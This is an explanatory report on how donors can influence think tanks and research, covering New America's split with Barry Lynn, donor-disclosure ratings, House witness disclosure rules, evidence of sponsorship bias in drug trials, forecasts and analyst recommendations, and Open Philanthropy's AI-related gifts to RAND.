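Colleagues, as well as presidents, can pass on pressure from funders. Many of RAND's staff did so over the 1969 letter on Vietnam because they feared RAND would lose Air Force money. At both RAND and New America, people who may not have disputed the critics' findings had reason to want the critics silent.

Besides donating, Schmidt had chaired New America's board for eight years while one of its programs studied his industry, and according to the Washington Examiner he had recruited Slaughter. The Defense Department's rule on trustees who also sit on contractors' boards did not apply to a privately funded think tank.

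An AI forecasting group could run into the same trouble. One of its teams might study AI safety with money donated by a developer, while another takes none of that money and forecasts that the developer's revenue will stall. The forecasters could truthfully say that the developer had not funded their report, but publishing it would still put their colleagues' salaries at risk.

### What New America changed

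Twenty-five current and former fellows, including the journalists George Packer and Nikole Hannah-Jones, wrote to the board on 2 September asking for assurance that New America's work was independent. "Nothing less than the integrity of the institution is at stake," they wrote, according to The Hill's *Think tank's fellows lash out over firing of Google critic*. They also said that they themselves had never felt pressure from donors, VICE News reports. This is evidence in New America's favor, though most fellows were not writing about Google. Several fellows eventually left.

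The board stood by Slaughter and hired a consultant, Jon Huggett, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with New America. Most of the employees he spoke to were confident of its intellectual independence and did not think a funder had forced Lynn out. They knew the people involved better than any outsider did, but they were speaking to the board's consultant shortly after the president had dismissed a critic. One of them told him, "We do stifle internal critics: Sometimes we fire them."

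After his review and an internal one, New America began publishing the amount and purpose of each donor's gift, set up a committee on reputation and risk, and told donors more clearly that it would keep editorial control. It chose not to adopt a policy on whether staff should warn donors in advance about unwelcome work. Lynn and Slaughter had fought over that question, so a researcher who criticized a donor the following year could not have known what was expected. New America also kept putting nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms in its negotiated severance deals, which made outsiders less likely to hear about another dispute.

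Funders continued to support New America after the split. *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader* (Hackett, 2017) reports that Google promised to keep giving, and New America beat its fundraising goal for 2017. Huggett told the board that two funders had given him more reasons to back New America than 30 staff had. Companies supplied 8 percent of its funding that year, down from 12 percent, but the drop could equally reflect growth in other gifts or caution by the companies or New America. Slaughter remained chief executive until June 2026, according to Princeton University's *Anne-Marie Slaughter*.

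### The Open Markets Institute

Lynn's team first regrouped as Citizens Against Monopoly, chaired by Zephyr Teachout, an unpaid Open Markets fellow. Morris (2017) reports in *‘Censored’ by Google, Barry Lynn Doubles Down on Anti-Monopoly Crusade* that by mid-September the group had become the Open Markets Institute. Foer joined its board.

The Open Markets Institute still criticizes Google. When the Commission later fined the company €3 billion over its advertising business, the institute's Europe director praised the decision in the institute's *The European Commission Cracks Down on Google*, much as Lynn had praised the earlier one. New America's website still has Lynn's 2017 statement and lists Open Markets as a "Former Program".

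Lynn had two months' notice, a well-known subject and a major newspaper willing to tell his story, advantages that most researchers in his team's position would lack. If a think tank quietly declined to renew a junior analyst's contract, she would have none of these, and the public would probably never learn why she left.

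## Does publishing the list of donors protect research?

Publishing a donor list helps outsiders look for bias, but researchers remain just as dependent on their donors. American law does not require think tanks to name their donors publicly. Some have done so after a scandal. New America, for example, then began publishing the amount and purpose of each gift. Others have disclosed their donors in response to groups that rate think tanks on how much they disclose.

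### Transparify's stars

Transparify, a nonprofit initiative based in the country of Georgia, began the first worldwide rating of think tanks' funding disclosure in 2013. Two raters separately checked what each think tank had published on its website. Transparify's *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them 2016?* (2016) gives the rating scale.

| Stars | What the think tank publishes |
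|---|---|
| 5 | All donors, with the amounts they gave for particular projects |
| 4 | All donors above $5,000, in at least four bands, with no more than 15 percent anonymous |
| 3 | All or most donors, in two or three broad bands |
| 2 | All or many donors, with little or no financial information |
| 1 | Some donors |
| 0 | Nothing relevant or up to date |

In 2013, 25 of the 169 think tanks in the sample had four or five stars. By 2016, 67 did, though 87 still had two stars or fewer. Transparify's *How Transparent are Think Tanks* (2014) found only two American think tanks with five stars, compared with three in Montenegro.

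The ratings probably caused some of the improvement. CMI's *Promoting transparency among nonprofit organizations* reports that Transparify emailed the directors of all 169 think tanks months before it published any ratings. After British think tanks did poorly in 2015, Transparify concentrated on them, and their average score rose from 2.0 to 3.4 stars in a year. Scores in Canada and Latin America, which it had not made a priority, barely changed. Transparify was assessing its own campaign, but other people could check the ratings against the think tanks' websites.

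Open Society Foundations, which paid for the 2016 report, also gives money to several American think tanks. Transparify's last edition, published in 2018, rated nearly 100 think tanks as broadly or highly transparent, according to the Tax Justice Network (2018), a campaign group that had itself received five stars.

Transparify's star ratings depend on what a think tank chooses to publish. In 2016 it gave four stars to the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank. Leaked documents later showed that the institute and the government of Bahrain had agreed to keep most of Bahrain's donations secret. A 2017 LSE blog post estimates that this money may have been nearly half of the institute's funding.

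### The Quincy Institute's tracker

The Quincy Institute launched its Think Tank Funding Tracker in January 2025 to replace Transparify's outdated ratings of US think tanks. The tracker first covered 50 leading think tanks and now covers 75 that work on foreign policy. The institute's researchers collect donor lists and annual reports, then add up the money from foreign governments, the US government and about a hundred large defense contractors.

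The tracker awards up to five stars. A think tank gets one star each for publishing a list of donors, for updating it every year, and for having no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more. It gets two more for giving exact amounts, or one more for sorting donors into at least four bands by amount. A list without amounts or bands can earn at most three stars.

In the first edition, the Quincy Institute gave 18 of the 50 think tanks no stars because they disclosed almost nothing. In the 2026 edition, 30 of the 75 named no donors, according to *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks* in Responsible Statecraft, the institute's own magazine. The rise from 36 to 40 percent doesn't show that think tanks became more secretive, because the institute added 25 organisations to the sample.

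The first edition counted more than $110 million from foreign governments and $34.7 million from defense contractors between 2019 and 2023. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) gives the totals for 2024 as over $25 million and $7 million. These figures are too low because the tracker counts only the bottom of any band a think tank reports, and counts nothing for think tanks that name no donors. For example, the Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) puts the embassy of the United Arab Emirates in a band of "$1,000,000+", so the tracker would count $1 million even if the embassy gave three times as much. The Atlantic Council ranks first for money from defense contractors, but a more secretive think tank could be receiving more.

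According to its *About* page, the Think Tank Funding Tracker also leaves out anything that reporters or leaked emails revealed. This keeps the data consistent, but Bahrain's secret payments to the IISS would not have appeared even if the IISS had been an American think tank.

A bigger gap for research on AI is that the tracker does not count donations from foundations, wealthy individuals or most technology companies. An AI developer could be a think tank's largest donor and still not be included in its total.

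The Quincy Institute is also rating its rivals. It gave itself four stars, and it takes no money from foreign governments. Its *Overview* lists its own donors in bands, with the MacArthur Foundation and Stand Together Trust among those that gave $500,000 or more. The institute's opposition to military intervention affects how it interprets its data. In a 2026 press release, it suggested that the funding "might explain" why so many think tanks had backed the war with Iran, although it had warned in its 2025 report that none of the data implied causation. The donor data are easier to trust than the press release because anyone can compare them with the original lists.

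### British ratings

In 2012, volunteers in Britain started Who Funds You?, a project that graded think tanks from A to E on how open they were about their funding. The news site openDemocracy took it over in 2022. Its *Who Funds You?* (2023) graded 64 organisations and found that eight of the 14 most influential disclosed little about their funding. Lawmakers mentioned those eight 229 times in a year, compared with 418 times for the five influential think tanks with A or B grades. Openness does not seem to have reduced the influence of those five, though lawmakers still mentioned the think tanks that disclosed little.

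The project now belongs to the Great Call Cooperative, which supports it along with subscribers and individual donors. It can no longer afford to assess every think tank. Since 2024 it has concentrated on the most influential and the least open, according to Who Funds You?'s *The Ratings*. In October 2026 it added an E* grade for organisations that seem to have hidden their funding deliberately. It does not verify most of what think tanks disclose, and according to Who Funds You?'s *FAQs*, it does not know whether they are telling the truth.

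Some money can be traced without the think tank's help. *Following the money* (Wilkins, 2023) used mainly American tax filings to find about $8.7 million that American donors had given since 2000 to three British think tanks or their American fundraising arms. Wilkins runs a think tank, Centre, which disclosed this study's funding more fully than most of the organisations it ranked disclosed their own. Garvin Brown, a retired drinks executive, paid £10,000 for the study. Centre put the contract and invoice on its website and mentioned that Brown also supports Chatham House, another British think tank.

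### What a reader can learn about one donor

The form of donor disclosure matters, and it differs among three American think tanks. The Niskanen Center itemizes its grants. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which studies defense, groups its donors into bands by amount given. RAND names its larger funders without giving amounts. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave to Niskanen and CNAS, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funds work at RAND.

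| | Niskanen Center | CNAS | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the list covers | Active grants of $10,000 or more, with dates and departments | One year's donors, in eight bands | Funders whose active projects totaled at least $100,000 |
| Donor | Hewlett | Hewlett | Packard |
| Amount | $1.6 million in three grants | $100,000 to $249,999 | At least $100,000 |
| Purpose | $1 million for general operations, $400,000 for climate, $200,000 for state capacity | Not given | Not given |

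Niskanen's list also includes Packard, which gave the center $750,000 over three years for work on governance and on the government's ability to carry out its policies. RAND's list shows only that Packard gave $100,000 or more, so the total could have been several million.

The itemized list lets a reader work out how much each program depends on one donor. Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, has 11 grants on Niskanen's list worth $7.8 million, about 43 percent of the value of all the grants shown. For the criminal justice program, its share is 92 percent. Someone reading a Niskanen paper on prisons would want to know the second figure, and neither of the other lists would let them calculate it. (The figures are approximate, since the grants run for different periods and Niskanen lets donors opt out of being named.)

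Donor lists that report donations in bands are least precise about the largest ones. CNAS put Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI policy research, in its top band for the year to September 2023. That band starts at $500,000 and has no upper limit. Google.org, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon Web Services appear in lower bands, but the list doesn't show whether any of their money paid for research on AI.

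RAND's list is the least informative of the three, but its research standards also call for researchers to explain the funding of each study. Those explanations are more useful to someone reading a particular report than to someone asking how much RAND depends on one source. The list also doesn't help a reader identify the donor behind most of the gifts RAND was still owed in 2025.

Even Niskanen's list doesn't show what donors asked for. In 2016 CNAS received $250,000 to write a private report on an international agreement that made it harder for the United Arab Emirates to buy armed drones. Michèle Flournoy, then its chief executive, sent the proposal to the Emirati ambassador and asked whether it was "what you had in mind". After reading the finished report, he wrote that it would "help push the debate in the right direction". An itemized list would have shown the payment but not this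 exchange, which the public learned about only from leaked emails.

### Witnesses before Congress

Think tanks must disclose some of their funding when their staff testify to the House of Representatives. Witnesses from outside government must report the amount and source of any federal grants, federal contracts or foreign government payments that they or the organisation they represent have received, if the money relates to the subject of the hearing. Representative Jackie Speier proposed the current rule on foreign money after the 2014 *New York Times* investigation, and the House adopted it in 2015.

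*Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, examined witnesses' disclosure forms from three House committees for 2016 to 2018. About 10 percent of nongovernmental witnesses before the Foreign Affairs Committee filed no form, and 77 percent reported no relevant foreign money. For the Armed Services Committee, 77 percent had no publicly available form, though the committee said it had failed to post some of them. For the Appropriations Committee, seven witnesses reported foreign money, and three of them gave details.

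Witnesses decide for themselves what is "related" to a hearing. None of the Atlantic Council's forms reported relevant foreign money, although its major donors included more than a dozen foreign governments or companies owned by them. The House Rules Committee told POGO that witnesses need not report their employer's funding if they are invited to give their personal views, even though committees often listen to them because of the think tank they work for.

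Naz Durakoglu of the Atlantic Council testified in 2017 about democracy in Turkey without reporting that a Turkish government agency had given the council money. She had not known about the gift, and later tried to correct her disclosure form. The subcommittee's staff told her that this was unnecessary and impossible, because the form was already in the record.

The House has since broadened the rule. Sludge (2021), a news site that covers money in politics, reports that Flournoy left one of her outside positions off her form when she testified on NATO in March 2020. By late 2021, witnesses also had to report whether they were a fiduciary, such as a director, of an organisation with an interest in the hearing. Official texts differ on how far back witnesses must look. The U.S. House of Representatives' print of the rules for the Congress that began in 2025 covers the current calendar year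 and the two before it, but a House witness form quotes the same clause as covering the past 36 months.

The House has no formal penalty for an incomplete form. LegiList summarizes a 2021 proposal to bar witnesses who knowingly hid foreign payments from testifying to the committee, but the House never passed it. The Senate has no equivalent rule.

Witnesses also do not have to report donations from companies, a gap the Quincy Institute points out in the case of weapons makers. An analyst whose think tank got a third of its money from an AI developer could testify on AI regulation without mentioning it. The Think Tank Transparency Act, which has not become law, would not change this, since it covers donations from foreign governments.

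### What happens when advisers disclose

These measures assume that people who know about a conflict of interest will allow for it correctly. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They paid students for accurate estimates of the value of coins in a jar, which the students saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine the jar closely and gave each estimator a written suggestion.

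The researchers paid some advisers for the accuracy of the estimator's guess. They paid the rest more when the guess was high, and told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest. On average, the advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24.

Disclosure made the advice worse. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount what they said, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned. Estimators did discount the advice, guessing about $6 below it when they knew of the conflict, compared with about $3 when they didn't. But the advice rose by $4, so the estimators who knew guessed about $18 instead of $17. They also earned less than the estimators who didn't know, while their advisers earned more.

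The students who gave advice about the jar of coins were strangers who would not have to justify it. A think tank has a reputation to protect, critics who can read its work, and colleagues who would object to a wild exaggeration. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a think tank would exaggerate more after publishing its donors, but better evidence that readers don't know how much to discount advice after a disclosure. Someone who learns that a chip buyer paid for a forecast of demand for data centers still can't tell whether the forecast is 5 percent too high, 50 percent too high or correct.

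Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Having to disclose it made them more likely to refuse, and the advice improved. This evidence suggests that disclosure helps most when a think tank can afford to refuse the money.

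Readers can also discount research too much because of who funded it. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of each trial and its funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had paid for the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. The doctors marked down rigorous trials about as much as poor ones. A forecasting group that does careful work for an AI developer could expect readers to discount its work in the same way, which gives it a reason to keep the client's name secret.

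Disclosure can still help other people investigate, a use that these experiments did not test. A reporter who knows that Arnold Ventures pays for nearly all of a program can read ten years of its papers and look for one that Arnold would have disliked. Without the list, the reporter wouldn't know what to look for. But publishing the list does not make the program's staff less worried about their next grant.

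## How far does the payer's interest show up in findings and forecasts?

When an interested party pays for research, the results tend to favor it. Drug and device companies' own studies favor their products about a quarter more often than other studies do. Forecasts can be much further off. For example, passenger forecasts for new railways have averaged about twice the actual traffic. It is hard to say how much of either gap comes from pressure on researchers, because a payer can also hire people who already agree with it or publish only the results it likes.

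### Drug and device studies

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, covers 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers draw on more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

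The reviewers found that company-sponsored studies reported results favorable to the product 1.27 times as often as independent studies did (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies of a drug favored it, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 percent of its maker's studies did. These risk ratios do not measure how much better the drug looked. Nineteen papers examined the size of the benefit, but they reported their data too differently for the reviewers to combine them.

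The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The pattern also isn't uniform across medicine. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, and only five of them found a link with positive results.

Sloppy methods do not explain the gap. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as others at assigning patients to treatments at random, concealing upcoming assignments from the staff who enrolled patients, following patients to the end, and reporting all the outcomes. They were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, so a reader who used only these checks would have trusted them slightly more.

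The checks help a reader judge whether researchers ran a study fairly, but not whether the sponsor chose a study likely to produce the result it wanted. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist quoted in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), says companies prefer composite outcomes, which count several kinds of event together. Suppose a trial of a new device has 1,000 patients in each group, and 30 patients die in each group, but the group with the device has 120 hospital stays and the other has 170. Counting deaths and hospital stays together gives 150 events against 200, so the company can report a 25 percent reduction without breaking any rule, although the device saved no lives.

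In company-sponsored studies, the conclusions also agreed with the results less often than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, complained to Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard tool for judging such studies includes sponsorship as a risk of bias.

Handing the data to outside analysts may not do much to reduce the sponsor's influence on the findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 company-sponsored trials. The results favored the sponsor in 93 percent of the trials analyzed only by company analysts and in 87 percent of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. An outside analyst who receives a finished trial cannot change what it compared. Both percentages are probably higher than in ordinary trials, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a treatment that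 works.

### The same drugs with different funders

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that a psychiatric drug appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. The paper compared trials of the same combinations of drugs to test whether companies get better results simply because they pay for trials of better drugs.

ScienceBlog gives the example of the antidepressants Effexor and Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding. These 17 trials are weak evidence by themselves, because a split at least this favorable to Wyeth would occur about one time in eight if funding made no difference. Oostrom's conclusion rests on a larger set of trials.

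She checked whether the companies' trials differed in length, dosage, number of patients, or the patients' age, sex and severity of illness. These differences explained little of the gap, but publication bias, the tendency for favorable results to reach print more often, was important. Suppose two drugs work equally well, and a company runs 24 trials comparing them. Its drug wins 12 and loses 12. If the company publishes every win and only two of the losses, its drug will have won 12 of the 14 published trials, even if all 14 were honest and well run.

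Researchers can detect selective reporting when someone outside the company holds a record of every trial. Chan and colleagues compared 274 trial protocols from a Danish ethics committee with the reports that followed, according to the James Lind Library, which documents the history of fair tests in medicine. The trial researchers had reported outcomes selectively, based on statistical significance, but denied suppressing anything. Other teams have compared published trials with the files that companies must submit to US drug regulators.

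Oostrom thinks registering trials in advance may reduce the bias. But a register would not help if the sponsor can veto publication. Redberg describes a study at her university which found that a generic thyroid drug was equivalent to the branded version. A journal was about to publish the study when the authors had to withdraw it, because their agreement gave the brand's maker final approval, and it was published only later.

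### Economic models and animal studies

Cost-effectiveness studies are more like forecasts than trials are, because the analyst must make assumptions about costs and benefits years ahead. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention* reviews such studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Every company-sponsored study found the sponsor's drug good value compared with the alternatives it considered, which sometimes included rival statins. Where two companies compared their drugs with each other for similar patients, their conclusions could not both have been right.

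But the sponsor's interest does not always push results upward. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reached the conclusion in its title by combining 49 animal studies. One possible reason is that companies use animal studies to decide whether to pay for expensive human trials, so an exaggerated result could cost them a lot of money. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies had favorable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 for the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

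### Passenger and traffic forecasts

Transport planners forecast how many people will use a new railway or road, and these forecasts can later be checked against actual use. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013) compares 210 forecasts from 14 countries with the traffic in each project's first year. It uses the forecast that decision makers had when they approved the project. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), a later summary of this research, adds construction cost figures from a separate set of projects.

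| | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with traffic data | 25 | 183 |
| Actual traffic compared with forecast, on average | 51 percent lower | 10 percent higher |
| Projects with traffic more than 20 percent below forecast | 84 percent | 21 percent |
| Projects with traffic more than 20 percent above forecast | None | 28 percent |
| Average cost overrun | 45 percent | 20 percent |

Traffic 51 percent below forecast means the forecast was about twice the actual figure, so the researchers also describe the average overestimate as 106 percent. That average excludes two German rail projects with unusually high traffic. Including them lowers it to a still large 65 percent. Cost and traffic errors also compound. A railway that costs 45 percent more than planned and carries half the forecast passengers costs about three times as much per passenger as its backers promised.

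Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the rail forecasts were too consistently high to be honest mistakes. Rail projects usually compete harder for public money than roads do, so their promoters gain more from a high forecast. The forecasts had not improved in 30 years, which is surprising if poor methods were the only problem. The researchers also collected explanations for the errors in 234 projects, and "deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common for rail. For roads, the main explanations were technical, such as poor data on how many trips people make.

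These explanations are weaker evidence than the traffic counts. Some came from project managers and some from researchers, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues could not fully separate the two. They also had no independent forecasts of the same railways to compare with the promoters' forecasts. The road projects are an imperfect substitute because they also went over budget, and their planners may have been less neutral than they appear from the traffic figures.

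Rail forecasts could also look inflated without any dishonesty, because the study covers only projects that went ahead, and a government is more likely to build a railway with a high forecast. Suppose a government is choosing among five lines, each of which would carry 100,000 passengers a day. An unbiased forecaster is equally likely to predict 60,000, 100,000 or 140,000 for each line, and the government builds the line with the highest forecast. That forecast will average about 135,000, so traffic on the chosen line will fall short by about 35,000 on average. This effect could account for part of the rail gap, particularly if rail projects face stiffer competition, but it probably can't explain an average forecast of twice the actual traffic.

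Forecasters can also make large errors that have little to do with the payer. Danish road traffic fell during the oil crises of the 1970s, and forecasters assumed the decline would last. Traffic recovered in the 1980s, and the average error grew from 3 to 55 percent in about a decade, mostly because the forecasts were too low. A forecaster of AI progress could make the same mistake by treating one slow or fast year as a lasting trend.

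Early results from a later US government study suggested that forecasts had improved somewhat. Of 19 new rail projects, 68 percent carried less than four-fifths of the forecast traffic, compared with 84 percent in the earlier sample. With so few projects, the difference could be due to chance.

### Stock analysts

When a company first sells shares to the public, a bank called the underwriter manages the sale. The bank also employs analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. In the 1990s, an analyst who helped win underwriting business could earn a bonus two to four times that of one who did not.

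Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), studied 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. In the year after each offering, they found 112 "buy" recommendations by the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 by analysts elsewhere. A year after a recommendation, the underwriters' picks had returned 5.3 percentage points less than shares in companies of similar size, while the other analysts' picks had returned 13.1 points more.

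The 18.4-point gap is large but imprecise. Its standard error is about 8 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 34 points. When Michaely and Womack adjusted for company size, industry and the timing of the recommendation, the gap fell only to 15.5 points.

They also compared each bank with itself. For 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, the shares the bank recommended did better when the company was not its client. If clients and other companies were equally likely to do better, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1 percent of the time. Worse analysts at the underwriting banks therefore can't fully explain the difference.

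The underwriters may still have believed their recommendations. Michaely and Womack acknowledge that a company may choose a bank because the bank's staff already think highly of it, and that an analyst who has worked on a share sale may become attached to his first opinion. The shares underwriters recommended had fallen by 1.6 percent in the previous 30 days relative to similar companies, while those recommended by other analysts had risen by 4.1 percent. This led Michaely and Womack to suspect that banks were trying to prop up falling shares, but an analyst who sincerely admired a company would also see a lower price as a bargain.

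Underwriters' recommendations did worse than those of other analysts. *Conflict or Credibility* defends the arrangement on the grounds that underwriters' research gave investors favorable inside information that companies could not safely disclose themselves, but if this were the main effect, the recommendations should have done better. Investors seem to have partly allowed for the conflict, since share prices rose 2.7 percent around an underwriter's recommendation and 4.4 percent around another analyst's. Like the students in the coin-jar experiment, they did not discount the advice enough.

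It is less clear whether underwriters' analysts also distort their earnings forecasts, which investors can check against a company's next results. Michaely and Womack cite one study that found these forecasts as accurate as other analysts' and another that found them significantly more optimistic.

A bank may also want to please companies it has never worked for, so *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) counted potential clients as well as existing ones when measuring analysts' conflicts of interest. A forecasting group that has never taken money from an AI developer might have a similar conflict because it hopes for future funding.

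### Four explanations for a gap

Paid and independent work can differ because the researcher is pressured or honestly optimistic, because the payer chooses a sympathetic researcher, or because only some results are published. Suppose five forecasters, working independently, would predict that demand for data centers will grow 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4-fold. A company that wants a high number publishes a forecast of 4. It may have hired the forecaster who believed 3 and pressed her to raise her forecast, hired the one who believed 4, or paid all five and released only the highest forecast. If demand only doubles, four of the five were honestly too optimistic before anyone paid them.

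The published forecast is the same in each case, so researchers need other evidence to tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | Evidence that would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| Pressure on the researcher | Drafts from before and after the payer commented, or the same person's forecasts for payers with different interests |
| Choice of a sympathetic researcher | What the researcher had published before the payer hired her |
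| Honest optimism | Forecasts of the same event by people with no interested payer, which would also be too high |
| Selective publication | A complete record of the studies that payers commissioned, compared with the ones that appeared |

Honest forecasters can be far too optimistic even without a payer. Flyvbjerg and colleagues retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members privately estimated that the job would take 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years.

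Showing railway planners the record of similar railways could test whether they are honestly optimistic or inflating their forecasts to win funding. Planners who are honestly optimistic should lower their forecasts, but the record will make little difference to those seeking funding unless someone outside the project enforces the correction.

It is harder to tell whether a payer pressured a researcher or chose a sympathetic one, because the payer usually makes the choice. But researchers can study what happens afterwards. If a company chooses an analyst because he sincerely thinks well of it, he should still downgrade its shares after bad news. If he is consistently slower to do so than other analysts, pressure or stubbornness would explain it better than sympathy alone.

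Ideally, companies would pay into a common fund and somebody else would choose the researchers. Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, told the National Academies workshop that Bero had worked at two institutions that tried such a fund, and that the companies withdrew their money. Sah presumed they did so because they had lost the recognition and influence they wanted. Payers may therefore be least willing to join the design that would best measure their influence.

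*Delay and Secrecy*, a study of German academics, adjusted statistically for possible differences between researchers who seek outside sponsorship and those who do not, and still found that industry sponsorship restricted the disclosure of their work. It did not measure whether their findings favored the sponsor.

### Why think tanks are harder to measure

Most evidence on whether funders influence think tanks comes from cases and interviews, because think-tank papers are much harder to compare than drug trials. Hundreds of trials may test whether one drug works better than another and measure the result on the same scale. Two think tanks rarely study the same question about Arctic policy, and readers may disagree on whether a paper's recommendations favor a funder such as Norway.

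A funder's influence is also harder to trace at think tanks than in medical trials because the records are worse. Most medical trials name their sponsor, but many think tanks name no donors or do not show which donor paid for which program. No ethics committee keeps a list of the papers scholars planned and then dropped. A simple comparison of funded and unfunded papers also could not separate the donor's influence from opinions the scholars already held.

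A study could follow the same scholars as donors come and go. If a program's papers became friendlier to a country after its government started funding the program, and less friendly after it stopped, differences in scholars' prior opinions would not explain the change. The researchers would need to know when each gift began and ended, and to have the papers graded for friendliness by readers who didn't know those dates. They would also have to allow for events, since a coup could change scholars' opinions and end the gift at the same time.

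AI forecasts would be easier to compare than policy papers if groups with different funders answered the same questions about specific dates, such as how much electricity US data centers will use in 2030. Researchers could check whether the answers differed in the direction of the funders' interests without waiting until 2030. They would still need to know who paid each group and whether the group or its client had withheld other forecasts.

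## How did gifts for AI work affect trust in RAND?

Gifts for AI work gave members of Congress and some of RAND's staff reason to doubt RAND's independence, but it doesn't seem to have lost many clients or donors over them. The largest known donor was Open Philanthropy, which worries about AI catastrophes and whose main backer owned part of the AI developer Anthropic. Critics have not produced evidence that Open Philanthropy told RAND what to conclude. The funder's choice of whom to support probably mattered more than any instructions.

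### Open Philanthropy's gifts

Open Philanthropy funded Jason Matheny's work for years before he became RAND's president in 2022. He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), then worked in the Biden White House. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding.

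The gifts to RAND appear in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are Open Philanthropy's main backers.

| Date | Amount | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | About $5.5 million | Fellowships and research on emerging technology |
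| October 2023 | $10.5 million | A technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a China research center and a research fund |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | The training program and the research fund |
| By 2025 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

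The April figure is an inference from a total of $16 million for 2023 that Senator Ted Cruz later cited. The six gifts add up to about $32 million. Over three years that is about 2 percent of RAND's spending, but it must have been a much larger share of its spending on AI. (RAND's accounts don't say how much of the rise in its contributions in fiscal 2025 was for AI.)

Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend the money. He used some of it for the graduate school and for research on China, so not all of it went to studies of AI. In explaining one of the 2024 gifts, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had been "impressed with Matheny's past work" at a US intelligence research agency, at CSET and in the White House. Because it already knew his judgment, it had little need to attach conditions.

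Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the gifts. He also sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

### The executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies developing certain powerful models to report to the government on their training, safety tests and security. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts, particularly for that section. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts come from Cruz's letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published.

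Politico also described Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, as well-known effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Many members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious risks.

Sella Nevo, who ran RAND's Meselson Center for research on biological threats and emerging technology, gave the fullest reply to the Politico report. He told VentureBeat that the report's "conspiratorial tone" made ordinary work look improper. RAND had advised policymakers for decades, he said, and "It is literally what we do." He said that neither he nor his center had known about the order, and that its rules on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) repeated commitments the White House had obtained from companies months before his team's report on the subject. He accepted that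 the center's work might have indirectly influenced other parts of the order. A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in the order and that RAND's researchers had offered technical expertise on request.

Nevo was right that RAND has always advised the government, but usually a publicly identified agency pays for that advice. If gifts paid for the researchers' time on the order, a donor was subsidizing advice on rules for an industry in which its main backer, Moskovitz, had a stake. He had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

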